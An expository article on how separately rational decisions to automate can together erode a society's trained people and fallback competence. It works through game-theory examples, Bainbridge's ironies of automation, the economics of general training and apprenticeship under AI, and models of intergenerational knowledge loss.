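# How Individually Rational Automation Can Erode a Society's Capacity to Manage Without It

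## How sensible separate decisions add up to a shared loss

Automation is the transfer of a task from people to a machine or a computer program. Organisations usually automate to save money or time, and they keep the savings, but others can bear part of the harm. When an office stops doing a job by hand, it also stops teaching newcomers to do it, so other offices will have fewer trained people to hire or to call on in an emergency.

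A society's *societal capacity* consists of the trained people, working institutions and shared knowledge it uses to carry out essential tasks. One part of this is *fallback competence*, people's ability to do a task when the automated system fails, is withdrawn, or meets a case it cannot handle. Some researchers argue that organisations which each automate for good reasons may together erode this competence further than any of them would want. Most of the formal models of this process date from 2025 and 2026, and several are still working papers. The reasoning behind them is older and can be shown in a small example with invented numbers.

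### A loss that grows with every cut

Suppose 100 public agencies pay out benefits through automated systems, and each also keeps a team that can do the work by hand, at a cost of $1 million a year. When one agency's system fails, teams from the other agencies help, so each team lowers the expected yearly loss of every agency, including its own, by $30,000.

An agency that cuts its team saves 1 and loses 0.03, a net gain of 0.97, however many of the other 99 keep theirs. Cutting is what game theorists call a *dominant strategy*, the best choice for one party whatever the others do. All the agencies face the same calculation, so all of them cut. Each then saves 1 but loses 0.03 for each of the 100 cuts, or 3 in total. This leaves every agency 2 a year worse off than when they all had teams, a combined loss of 200 a year.

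Every agency has done its arithmetic correctly, but none can repair the result alone. An agency that brought its team back would give up 1 and itself receive a benefit of only 0.03. The outcome is the only *Nash equilibrium* in this case, meaning the only set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

The problem is that, of the 3 a year a team is worth in total, 2.97 goes to other agencies and never enters the budget of the agency that pays for it. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Medema (2020) credits the Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou with establishing external effects as part of economic thought, in books published in 1912 and 1920. John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had already described harmful externalities in the nineteenth century, but Medema notes that they hesitated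 to recommend state intervention because they feared it might do more harm than the externalities themselves.

An external cost does not by itself show that the agencies have cut too much. Write N for the number of agencies, c for the yearly cost of a team, and b for the amount by which one team lowers each agency's loss. A single agency cuts when b is less than c. The agencies as a group lose by that cut when N × b is more than c. Private and shared interest therefore conflict only when

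b < c < N × b

which, with 100 agencies and a cost of 1, means any b between 0.01 and 1. If each team lowered each agency's loss by only 0.005, it would be worth 0.5 in all and cost 1, and the agencies would be right to close every team even if they decided together. The example has the number 0.03 because someone chose it. For a real profession or public service nobody can read b off a balance sheet, and much of the disagreement about automation is in effect a disagreement about its size.

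The result also depends on who runs the agencies. One organisation that ran 34 of the 100 agencies would keep its teams, since each team would save it 34 × 0.03, or 1.02, for an outlay of 1. If 34 separate agencies made a pact to keep their teams, each would be 0.02 better off than if no agency had a team. But the 66 agencies outside the pact would each gain 1.02 with no outlay, and each member could do better by leaving.

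### The same agencies with a threshold

In that example, every team contributes the same small amount, however many others there are. But a mutual-aid roster needs enough people to cover a shift, and a training school needs enough students to stay open. Suppose the fallback works fully while at least 40 teams remain, and stops working altogether below that *threshold*. Without the fallback, each agency loses 3 a year on average, while a team still costs 1.

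What an agency should do now depends on the others.

| Other agencies with a team | Yearly cost to this agency if it keeps its team | Yearly cost if it cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 38 or fewer | 4 (the team, and the loss) | 3 |
| exactly 39 | 1 | 3 |
| 40 or more | 1 | 0 |

An agency gains by keeping its team only in the middle row, where its team is the fortieth. There are therefore two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In the first, no agency has a team, and an agency that restored its own would pay 1 and still lose 3. In the second, exactly 40 agencies have teams. None of the 40 wants to cut its team, because it would save 1 and lose 3, and none of the other 60 wants to add one, because it would pay 1 and change nothing. No other number is stable. With 41 or more teams, any agency that has one could cut it and save 1 without losing anything. With 1 to 39, each agency that still has a team could save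 1 by cutting it, since it loses 3 either way.

If all 100 agencies begin with a team, the first 60 cuts harm nobody. They save 60 a year in total, and a single owner of the whole system would make them too. The 61st cut leaves 39 teams. The agency that makes it saves 1 but loses 3, and each of the other 99 also loses 3, for a total loss of 300 a year. The remaining 39 teams then protect no one, so their agencies can sensibly close them. The lack of visible damage from the first 60 cuts, though real, would be no evidence that the next one was safe.

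An agency that knew how many agencies still had a team would keep its own once the count fell to 40. An agency that cannot see the count has to guess. Let p be the probability it gives to being decisive, meaning that exactly 39 of the others have a team. Cutting its team saves the agency 1 for certain and loses it 3 with probability p, so it cuts whenever 3p is less than 1, that is, when p is below one third.

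This test for keeping a team is hard to meet. An agency that thinks the number of other teams is equally likely to be anything from 35 to 44 puts p at one in ten, so it cuts its team. It would have to narrow the number down to 39 and one other possibility before keeping the team was clearly worthwhile. If the other 99 agencies decide independently, each with the same probability of keeping its team, p never rises above about 8 per cent, so an agency that assumes they decide this way will always cut its own.

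A decisive cut costs the agencies 300 in total, so a cut benefits them as a group, on average, only when p is below one in 300. When p is between one in 300 and one in three, the agency making the cut gains on average, but the expected cost to the group is greater than the saving. When p is one in ten, that expected cost is 30, for a saving of 1.

### What would have stopped it

Both examples can end with every agency having saved 1 and lost 3, but they differ in what would have prevented it.

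The gradual example is a prisoner's dilemma with 100 players. In the story that gives the dilemma its name, two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent. Assurances do not help, because an agency that fully believed the other 99 agencies' promises to keep their teams would still gain 0.97 by cutting its own. To prevent the cuts, someone has to change what each agency gains or loses by cutting, or take the decision away from it.

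The threshold example is mostly a coordination problem, in which more than one outcome is stable and the difficulty is reaching the good one. Assurances do help here. If the agencies drew up a list of 40 names, no agency on it would have a reason to leave as long as it trusted the other 39 to stay. An accurate public count of teams would also help a great deal. But the agencies' interests still conflict, since each would rather be among the 60 that pay nothing. There are roughly 10^28 ways to pick 40 agencies out of 100, and the agencies could lose the fallback while still arguing over the list.

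A single impatient decision-maker can produce a loss that looks similar from outside. Suppose an agency that shares nothing with any other closes its team. It saves 1 a year from the start, but it loses 3 a year from the sixth year, because until then enough former team members are still around to help. Over twenty years the agency saves 20 and loses 45. A manager who expects to leave after four years sees a saving of 4 and no loss. This case involves no externality between organisations, so agencies have nothing to agree on. Economists have models of such managers that require only one organisation.

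Imagining a merger of all 100 agencies helps tell the three problems apart. The prisoner's dilemma would disappear, because the new owner would count the whole 3 that each team is worth. The coordination problem would disappear too, because the owner could count its teams and stop at 40. The manager's impatience would remain. Real organisations can suffer from all three problems at once, and a manager's short horizon may make an agency more willing to rely on other agencies' teams. But a rule that fixes one problem may do nothing for another, as a public register of teams would do nothing about a manager who is leaving in four years.

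### Earlier versions of the argument

The best-known precursor of the gradual example is *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which the ecologist Hardin (1968) asked readers to picture a pasture open to all, where each herdsman tries to keep as many animals as he can. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Such a pasture is a *commons*, a resource that many people can use and that shrinks if they use it faster than it renews itself.

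Hardin's pasture also partly resembles the threshold example. He accepted that the arrangement might work tolerably for centuries, as long as war, poaching and disease kept the numbers of people and cattle well below what the land could carry. Up to that level, an extra cow doesn't harm the neighbours, much like the first 60 cuts.

Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, applies Hardin's argument about a shared pasture to professional skill. An organisation that cuts an entry-level job keeps all of the efficiency gain, while the loss of future expertise is spread over every organisation that relies on the profession. Lovett uses the structure of Hardin's argument without its fatalism, citing Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that have governed a commons successfully. He also says that the depletion of a whole profession is a prediction and has not yet been observed.

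An agency with no team differs a little from a herdsman because it stops contributing to a shared resource rather than taking from it. This is usually called free riding, and Lovett traces the point to Mancur Olson's 1965 work. Someone who will enjoy a shared benefit anyway has a reason to let others provide it, and that reason gets stronger as the group grows. If a team's total benefit is 3 and only two agencies share it, each agency gets 1.5 from its own team and so keeps the team. With a hundred agencies, each gets only 0.03 from its own team.

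Another problem with a fallback is that in most years nobody uses it. Weisbrod (1964) argued in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* that some goods people consume individually also have the character of collective goods, and that a subsidy may serve social welfare where private firms cannot provide them at a profit. People who may never use such a good can still value the assurance that it will be there, which economists call option demand. According to Krashinsky (1987), in *Option Demand Revisited*, Weisbrod had in mind goods for which demand is infrequent and uncertain and a decision to close down is irrevocable. Demand for a manual team is infrequent and uncertain, but whether closing it is irrevocable depends on how quickly people could relearn the work.

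Weisbrod assumed a seller who could charge each customer the most that customer would pay. Richard Zeckhauser pointed out in *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences* that a customer charged that much gains nothing from the purchase, and so has no reason to pay beforehand for the option to buy. He added that the framework left out risk, since people who do not know whether they will want something may value a way of spreading that uncertainty.

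Krashinsky makes the same objection about price but still thinks Weisbrod found something real. Actual sellers cannot charge each customer that way, and customers can free ride. In the gradual example, a team that could bill each of the other 99 agencies 0.03 a year would collect 2.97, almost three times its cost. But an agency that refused to pay would still enjoy the lower risk. If teams could turn away agencies that had not paid, the agencies could solve much of the problem through trade. The size of the problem therefore depends a good deal on how far the owner of a skill can withhold its benefits from others.

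Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, saw the town lose its passenger trains, which had been a fallback in bad weather. His 1966 article *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* concerns those trains. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), which quotes the article, describes the line as slow and uncomfortable but the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in every season. In good weather people drove, flew or took the bus. The line could not cover its costs from the remaining traffic and closed in May 1959. The closure dismayed people who had mostly been travelling by other means.

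Each traveller decided about one trip and was right to think that it would not determine whether the railway survived. The railway, however, had to make one large decision, whether to run or close. As in the example of the agencies, the outcome depended on a threshold, but here nobody could see the count. Kahn observed that each choice of the car over the train was also a small vote against having a train to choose later, although nobody intended it as one.

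Kahn proposed testing whether the closure was a mistake by asking each resident how much he would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service, and comparing the answer with what he actually spent on it. Kahn thought the pledges would have been larger, but his evidence was introspection. Even if he was right, the pledges might still have fallen short of what the trains cost to run, in which case closing the line was the better choice and the dismay was only ordinary regret at losing something that cost too much. The same question applies to every claim about a lost human skill, and hardly anyone has asked people what they would pledge to keep the skill.

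### The people who stay

So far we have assumed that a team stays the same, costs 1, and works when someone calls on it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to doubt this. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her short paper argues from other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

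She observed that designers who want to remove the unreliable human from a system still leave that human the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because the plant is behaving strangely at that point.

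Knowledge declines in a similar way. People learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that they would retain much from classroom teaching without practice. Operators also keep a mental picture of the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up, but an operator called in by an alarm has no such time. Watching for trouble is also hard, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

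Even a single plant with a single owner can lose its fallback in this way while the same people stay on the payroll. An agency could likewise report that it had kept its team even though the team could no longer do the work without automation. The loss may also go unnoticed for a generation. Bainbridge reported some concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on their skills", meaning those of former manual operators, and that later operators could not be expected to have these skills.

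Her remedies cost money. Operators could run the process by hand for a short part of each shift or practise on simulators, though nobody can simulate a fault they haven't foreseen. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need operators to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

As the systems improve, a competent team has less to do and costs more than 1 a year, because it no longer gets practice from real failures. Suppose that the loss of 3 a year in the threshold example stands for one failure every ten years that costs each agency 30. If failures become ten times rarer and no worse, the expected loss falls to 0.3 a year for each agency, or 30 for all of them, while the teams cost at least 40. On those figures, the agencies would be right to close the teams even if they decided together. But if the rarer failure costs each agency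 300, because by then nobody has another way to do the work, the expected loss is back at 3 a year for each agency and the teams are worth keeping.

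## The view that employers are using up a shared pool of expertise

An employer that needs an experienced engineer or analyst can usually hire one that another employer trained. Lovett argues that AI tempts all employers to rely on this at the same time. He treats the experts in a profession as a shared stock, which he calls the Cognitive Commons. The stock shrinks as experts retire and grows as beginners become experts.

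In his account, firms used to renew the pool of expertise without planning to. They hired juniors because somebody had to draft the standard documents and check the figures, and the juniors learned the profession by doing that work. The need for junior labour was a "hidden governance mechanism" that kept the pool filled. An employer that gives this work to AI loses its reason to hire juniors, even if it has no objection to training them.

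The pool of expertise can also fail to renew even if juniors keep their jobs. A junior using AI may produce work that once took years of experience, but without struggling through the problems that build judgement. Lovett calls the knowledge gained from this struggle Internalized Mastery, and skill at directing AI systems Distributed Mastery. If juniors acquired only Distributed Mastery, fewer and fewer people could do the work unaided, even though hiring figures would look healthy.

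### Why a shortage would arrive late

Lovett describes a sensible employer that has cut its junior jobs and plans to hire someone experienced when it needs deep expertise. The plan works for one employer because others spent years training the person it hires. One employer's cut also makes no visible difference to a profession of several hundred thousand people. But if most employers follow the same plan, too few of them will train the people they all expect to hire.

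He writes that experts on the market today learned their trade in jobs they were hired for 5 to 20 years ago. He therefore expects cuts that began in 2023 to affect the supply of experienced people only between 2030 and 2045.

An invented profession shows how such a delay works. It has 30,000 members who each work for 30 years, so 1,000 join and 1,000 retire every year, and 20,000 have at least ten years' experience. Employers then halve their intake to 500. For ten years the number of experienced members stays at 20,000, because everyone who reaches the ten-year mark joined before the cut. After that it falls by 500 a year. Even if employers restore the full intake as soon as the decline begins, the number keeps falling for another ten years, to 15,000, because the members reaching the ten-year mark during that time come from the reduced intakes.

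The delay makes Lovett's prediction hard to test, since experts would be plentiful today whether he is right or wrong. He cites payroll records in which young workers have fared worse in the jobs most exposed to AI, and a clinical study in which endoscopists became less accurate when working without AI. Neither measures a profession's stock of experts. A direct test would measure whether each new group of entrants is worse than the last at catching AI's mistakes.

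### Checking what AI produces

Lovett argues that somebody must still check the work AI does, and that checking requires the expertise that is disappearing. He calls this dependence the Validation Tether. This is his answer to employers who might say they will need fewer experts in future because AI will do the work.

People can learn to catch contradictions, bad formatting and nonsense by using AI a lot. Plausible but wrong answers are harder to catch. A physician has to notice that a diagnosis fits the symptoms but not the particular patient, and a software engineer has to notice that a program runs correctly but will be hard to maintain. Lovett thinks people learn to do this only by doing the work themselves for a long time. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* makes a similar claim about decisions under real uncertainty, where AI helps less and whether it helps at all depends more on the user's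 own knowledge.

The experiments Lovett cites only partly support him. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, 80.7 per cent of participants noticed errors in an AI system's recommendations but kept following the bad advice. They were deferring to the system, and more knowledge might not have changed that, though Lovett treats the result as a failure of the deeper kind of checking. He also says that checking requires a readiness to question as well as knowledge. In a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, elite management consultants did better with AI on tasks within its abilities and worse on tasks beyond them. This is closer to Lovett's point, although professional standing alone did not protect the consultants.

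The argument also assumes that AI will still need human checks in important work. Lovett says that if AI became fully reliable without them, the problem would be displaced workers, not lost expertise.

### Which professions are at risk

Lovett says his argument applies only under three conditions. First, AI must do the tasks on which beginners used to learn, so nursing and the building trades are less vulnerable. Second, the learning must be hard to reproduce outside a job, for instance in a university. Third, the profession must work like a commons, in which employers depend on a shared pool of expertise, cannot keep others out of it, and weaken its renewal when they cut entry-level jobs.

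Five factors then determine how vulnerable an occupation is. It is more vulnerable the more of the beginners' tasks AI can do and the more easily the work splits into separate pieces. It is less vulnerable if it has strict rules on supervised practice, if failures would be immediately visible and catastrophic, and if a professional association is strong enough to enforce training standards.

On this basis, Lovett considers software engineering, financial analysis and legal research more vulnerable than medicine or engineering. But he does not weight the factors, so they cannot settle cases where they point in different directions. For example, he names law as a strictly regulated profession but counts legal research among the vulnerable occupations.

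### Who pays for training

Lovett's argument rests on the older economic question of who will pay for *general training*, which is as useful to other employers as to the one that provides it. He takes the idea from *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1964), according to which a firm can profitably train someone if the training raises its later receipts or lowers its later spending by enough to cover the cost. The firm cannot count on that with general training, because the worker can leave.

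For simplicity, suppose a worker produces $50,000 a year and will work for one year after being trained. The training costs $20,000 and would raise her output to $80,000 at any firm. Rival firms would then offer her up to $80,000, so the firm that trained her would have to pay her $80,000 to keep her. Because it would never recover the $20,000, it will not pay for the training.

Lovett concludes that firms underinvest in general training. But the worker gains 30 from it, so she should be willing to take a wage of 30 instead of 50 while she learns. She then bears the cost and gets the benefit, and the training goes ahead. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke stress this point in *Beyond Becker*. By Becker's reasoning, there need not be a market failure in training as long as workers can pay for it, out of pocket or through lower wages. Too little training would take place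 only if workers were severely short of credit, and improving loans might then help more than subsidies. An employer that hired the trained worker would not be free riding either, since it would pay 80 for work worth 80.

That conclusion depends on employers competing hard for trained people. Stevens (1994), in *A Theoretical Model of On-the-Job Training with Imperfect Competition*, examined what happens when they don't. Suppose the trained worker, who still produces 80, can get only 70 in wages. She gains 20 from training, and whoever employs her gains 10. If she is as likely to leave as to stay, the firm that trains her can expect only 5 of that 10. Together, she and the firm expect 25 from training that produces 30, so they would turn down a course costing 27 even though it would produce more than it cost. The other 5 goes, on average, to a future employer that paid nothing towards the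 training.

Stevens found that this problem is worst when competition is moderate. With full competition, wages rise to 80 and the worker gets the whole return. With no competition, she cannot move to another firm, so the firm that trained her keeps whatever she does not get in wages. In between, other firms get part of the return, so too few workers are trained. In *Labour Contracts and Efficiency in On-the-Job Training* (1994), Stevens adds that the problem can get worse when employers have different information about what a trained worker is worth.

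The same gap between output and wages explains why some firms pay for general training. A firm that expects to keep 5 of the gain from training will pay up to 5 towards it. Lovett cites Acemoglu and Pischke's 1998 article *Why Do Firms Train?* among the work on why wages stay below output. This may happen because training raises a worker's pay by less than it raises her output, because her employer knows her ability better than outsiders do, or because few other employers compete to hire her.

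Even where poaching leads to too little training, a subsidy may not help. *Does Poaching Distort Training?* (Moen and Rosén, 2004) models a labour market in which workers and employers take time to find each other. If a firm and its employee can coordinate well, for instance through a long-term contract, these frictions do not distort training. If they cannot, people change jobs too often and get too little general training, but the amount of training is still the best that those constraints allow, and a subsidy reduces welfare.

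### Paying with work

These theories do not require AI, but it matters to them because most beginners pay for training by doing useful work for less than it is worth, and AI can take over that work. In *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives the example of a law firm that can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, which covers her salary while she learns. If AI reviews the contracts, she no longer brings in that money. Becker's firms would not pay for training because rivals might hire the trained worker, but the firms in Garicano's example would not pay because juniors no longer produce anything of value.

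Lovett makes the same point when he writes that AI removes the productive work through which people learned, when the incentive to train was already weak. But the apprentice's problem can arise between one master and one apprentice, without a shared pool.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model the relationship between a master and an apprentice. The apprentice has no money and cannot make a binding promise to pay later, so the master stretches out the training to get more work from her. Kim explains in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that AI has two opposing effects on this arrangement. It raises the level of skill an apprentice needs to be useful, because she must be able to do more than AI does alone. It may also increase how much a fully trained person can produce.

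The outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained graduate's output to that of a novice who can only just outperform AI. If this ratio is above *e* (Euler's number, about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is lower, the master has less knowledge left to sell and training gets shorter. Further advances in AI could then end training altogether.

A bare version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. The apprentice earns nothing while she trains but can leave at any time with what she has learned, so the master must always leave enough untaught to make staying worthwhile. With an interest rate of *r*, this means that her output can rise only at the rate *r* until it reaches that of a full expert, V. A longer apprenticeship gives the master more years of free work, but the apprentice has to begin at a lower level. An apprenticeship of T years is worth this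 much to the master at the start:

V × T × e^(−rT)

The master's return is greatest when T is 1/r, which means the apprentice begins at V/*e*, a little over a third of an expert's output. AI that produces less than V/*e* by itself does not change the arrangement. AI that produces more forces the apprentice to begin at a higher level, with less left to learn. If an expert produces twice as much as AI alone, training lasts 69 per cent as long as the master would like, and the master earns 94 per cent of the best possible return. If the expert produces only 1.2 times as much, those figures are 18 and 41 per cent. As AI improved, masters would hardly notice their returns falling at first, but the fall would later become steep.

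The ratio of an expert's output to AI's can fall even as experts improve. Suppose AI's output rises from 100 to 150, and an expert's output with AI's help rises from 300 to 360. The expert's lead has grown from 200 to 210, but the ratio has dropped from 3 to 2.4, and training is no longer guaranteed to be as profitable as before.

### Moving beginners to weaker mentors

When a master takes fewer apprentices, beginners can end up with poorer training even if they all find jobs. Suppose eight of ten beginners work under the best expert in their field and two under weaker ones. Automation then lets the best expert manage with four, and the other four find places with weaker mentors. All ten still have jobs, but only four will learn the best practice and pass it on. If someone trained by the best expert goes on to produce 100 units a year and anyone else 60, the ten will average 76 instead of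 92. The next generation's technology would have to raise output by 21 per cent just to make up for the poorer training. A count of entry-level jobs, one of the indicators Lovett proposes, would show no change.

Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models a whole economy around this kind of move. In this overlapping-generations model, everyone lives for two periods, first as a beginner and then as an expert, so each generation of experts teaches the next. Experts differ in their *tacit knowledge*, skill that nobody can fully write down and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. Each expert runs a project made up of routine tasks. Machines can do some of these tasks and beginners do the rest. A beginner acquires exactly the skill of the expert she works for.

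Every expert who runs a project needs more than one beginner, so there are not enough beginners for all the experts, and the least skilled experts train nobody. Average skill rises with each generation because only the more skilled experts pass on their knowledge, each to more than one beginner.

Beginners therefore compete for the best mentors by accepting lower wages. Wages cannot fall below zero, because beginners have no savings to pay for training and cannot borrow against future earnings. A lender could neither verify tacit knowledge nor repossess it. At the most skilled experts' firms, the wage reaches zero and more beginners want places than there are. Ide connects this with the long hours of junior bankers and with consulting firms such as McKinsey, which accepts 0.6 per cent of applicants. He grants that firms also turn people away to screen for ability.

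In the model, automation can be harmful because of the wage floor. Suppose a beginner works unpaid for a top expert and produces 60. Her training there will raise her lifetime earnings by 200 more than training at the best alternative, which would pay her a wage of 50. A machine then becomes available that would bring the expert 80 after its own cost. If the expert replaces her, he gains 20, while she loses 200 in training and gets 50 in wages, a net loss of 150. Both would be better off if she could pay the expert 21 to keep her place, but she is already giving all her labour and has nothing else to offer.

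#### What happens to growth

In the long run the economy in Ide's model grows each period by the factor

1 + g = (N − I)^θ

where N is the number of tasks in a project and I the number that machines can do. The difference, N − I, is the number of beginners each active expert takes on. The exponent θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how common exceptionally skilled experts are. If machines become able to do more of the tasks, I rises, each expert trains fewer people, and growth slows permanently.

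Output still jumps at first. With the numbers Ide uses for his charts, automation reduces the beginners per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Machines are better than beginners at the tasks they take over, which raises output by 41 per cent. The displaced beginners allow weaker experts to start their own projects, which adds another 19 per cent. Output is then 68 per cent higher than it would have been without the new automation. But the top 83 per cent of experts now train someone, up from the top 59 per cent, and growth slows from about 30 per cent a period to about 10. Output is only 41 per cent higher than it would have been after one period, and 19 per cent higher after two. The gain is gone by the third period, and by the fourth, output is 16 per cent lower than it would have been.

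Whether this is a loss overall depends on how much weight the future gets. Ide measures welfare by adding up the income of present and future generations, with later income discounted. He proves that there is a single threshold for the weight on later income above which automation reduces welfare. His chart numbers imply ten-year periods, with income discounted by 4 per cent a year. At that rate, leaving out the cost of machines, automation lowers welfare by about 18 per cent, but at 5 per cent a year it raises welfare by about 7 per cent. Ide compares automation only with not adopting it at all, so his result shows that adopting it can be worse than not adopting it but does not identify the best amount of automation.

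The permanent slowdown also depends on the assumption that, however far skill has advanced, there is always a reasonable supply of people or ideas that exceed that level by a fixed proportion. If exceptional skill is rarer than that, long-run growth fades to zero with or without automation.

#### When experts can take on more work

In the example so far, each expert runs only one project. If automation saves the best expert enough time to run a second project with four more beginners, all eight will again learn from her. Ide calls this a scale effect. When it is strong enough, automation spreads the best practice faster and raises growth.

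Automation can increase the number of beginners an expert trains only if removing a task frees more of her time than the task itself took, which is a demanding condition. If the time she spends supervising each task simply adds up, she can at best train as many beginners as before, even with machines that need no supervision. But if halving the human tasks in a project cut her time on it to a quarter, she could run four times as many projects with half as many beginners on each, and would train twice as many people. Scale effects also fail when machines are barely better than beginners, because such machines save little time.

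Technology that creates new tasks for beginners also raises growth in the model, provided the tasks are valuable enough for experts to adopt it. Automating tasks that teach beginners nothing does not harm training, and an expert with fewer beginners may teach each of them better.

Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of places better than a scale effect. He notes that this evidence doesn't cover where the affected juniors go next, and he has only anecdotal reports that graduates are joining smaller firms. He cites Oyer's finding that economists who graduated in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and did less well in research for years afterwards. This supports the idea that moving beginners to weaker employers does lasting harm, but it doesn't show that AI is moving them there.

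The machines in his model never fail, so fallback competence has no role in it. In the model, the best methods can fail to spread even while everyone stays in work and learns something. A profession could suffer that loss and still have plenty of people able to take over from a broken system, though their methods would be worse than they might have been.

### Which benefit goes unpaid

The term "commons" fits expertise less well than it fits grass, because hiring an expert does not use her up the way grazing uses up grass. Lovett describes access to the pool as "non-rivalrous", meaning that one party's use leaves no less for others. That is true of a published method but not of an expert's working week, which she can sell only once. Her expertise also belongs to her. Employers pay for it through her wages, and she can refuse to work for anyone who does not pay her.

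A firm that hires someone trained by another firm is therefore not necessarily free riding. If employers compete hard for her, her wage equals the value of her work, and she has already paid for her training by earning less as a beginner. In some of Lovett's examples of free riding, such as hiring experienced staff or consulting outside specialists, the firm pays for the expertise in this way.

If competition is weaker, the only free benefit her later employer gets is the difference between what she produces and what it pays her, which was 10 out of 80 in the earlier example. This difference shrinks as more employers bid for her, so it should be smallest for the experts employers most want.

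When a top expert replaces a beginner with a machine, the beginner loses something else, a trade that would have helped them both. Most of the training's value would have gone to her, and she would gladly have paid for it. The trade failed because she could not raise the money, not because anyone was free riding on her.

The remaining benefit goes to people who never employ the expert. A radiologist's salary pays for the scans she reads at her own hospital, but not for the lower risk at a hospital across town that could borrow her if its AI system failed. Lovett includes crisis response and regulatory oversight among the benefits that a profession's experts provide to everyone. These come closest to what he means by a commons, although "public good" would be more exact, since in ordinary times protecting one hospital doesn't reduce the protection available to another. The two hospitals could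 pay for some of this protection through a standby agreement, but that becomes harder as the number of beneficiaries grows.

Neither Lovett nor Ide estimates the size of any of these unpaid amounts. The amounts also need different remedies. A loan would let a beginner buy a place with a good mentor, but she would have no reason to borrow more to benefit a hospital that might one day need her help.

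## The view that private reliance on AI erodes public knowledge

A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants her own program to work. If she also posts an explanation on a public forum, she helps others who later run into the same bug but gains little herself. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) build a theory on cases like this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. People add to public knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems, so a tool that solves those problems for them can end these contributions.

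In this theory, the harm comes from good advice that people are right to take. Nobody has to lose a job or a mentor for it to happen, and the AI never breaks down. The working paper contains no data, so its results show what follows from its assumptions and do not measure anything that has happened.

### Learning for oneself and for everyone else

In the model, each person has to estimate both a general fact that is the same for everybody, such as how a disease works, and a fact specific to her own case, such as her patient's condition. The two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning that each is worth more to someone who has the other. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a strong version of this, in which getting the particular case right is worth nothing to someone who has the general question wrong.

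Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge and Y the precision of one person's knowledge of her own case. Her payoff is

A × P(X) + B × P(X) × P(Y) − effort^α / α

where P is the chance that an estimate of a given precision comes close enough to the truth. In the model's units, P is 68 per cent at a precision of 1 and 95 per cent at a precision of 4. A is the value of getting only the general question right, B is the extra value of getting her own case right as well, and the last term is what her effort costs her.

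Her effort improves her knowledge of her own case, and so does AI:

Y = s + λ × effort + τ

Here, s is what she knows without effort, λ is how much she learns per unit of effort, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice.

The same effort also yields a thin public signal about the general question. One person's signal is too small to change X, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. Added up over a community, the signals determine what the next generation inherits:

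1 / X_next = 1 / (X + μ × I × effort) + Σ²

I is the number of people whose learning the community pools, μ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes from one generation to the next. In this model, textbooks go out of date rather than vanish. If Σ² were zero, X would never fall, however little anyone learned, so the argument applies only to fields whose general facts keep changing.

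AI advice appears in the equation for Y but not in the one for X, so it affects general knowledge only by changing how hard people work. It leads them to work less because extra precision is worth less to someone who already has plenty. A small increase in precision raises the chance of being right nine times as much at a precision of 1 as at a precision of 4. General knowledge leads people to work harder, because it makes learning about their own case more worthwhile.

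### How better advice can leave people worse off

An example with invented numbers shows the two effects together. It uses α = 2, A = 0, B = s = λ = 1, μ × I = 30 and Σ² = 1/4. The table shows the state the community eventually settles into.

| Precision of AI advice | Effort (no AI = 100) | Right about the general question | Right about own case | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 72% | 65% |
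| 1 | 46 | 86% | 85% | 73% |
| 2 | 22 | 80% | 92% | 74% |
| 3 | 11 | 74% | 96% | 71% |
| 6 | 1 | 52% | 99% | 52% |

In this model, AI advice helps people if it is modestly accurate but eventually harms them if it is very accurate. Nobody would notice the harm at first. If advice with a precision of 6 arrived all at once, the first generation to use it would be right about both questions 89 per cent of the time, up from 65, because it would still have the general knowledge that earlier generations had built up. The fifth generation would be right 64 per cent of the time, and the figure would keep falling towards 52.

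By then a person who gave up AI would do even worse. She would be right about both only 37 per cent of the time, because her own effort could not restore the general knowledge that everyone had stopped producing. One of the 100 agencies would face the same problem if it alone brought back its team.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, whenever a mild condition on how much people know without effort holds, long-run welfare rises with the accuracy of AI up to some level and falls beyond it. For some values of the model's other parameters, that level is zero, so any increase in accuracy lowers long-run welfare.

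### When general knowledge collapses

In the table, general knowledge shrinks but survives. Whether it can disappear depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Economists measure this by an elasticity, which in the model is 1/(α − 1). A 10 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by 10 per cent if the elasticity is 1, as in the table, and by 41 per cent if it is 5.

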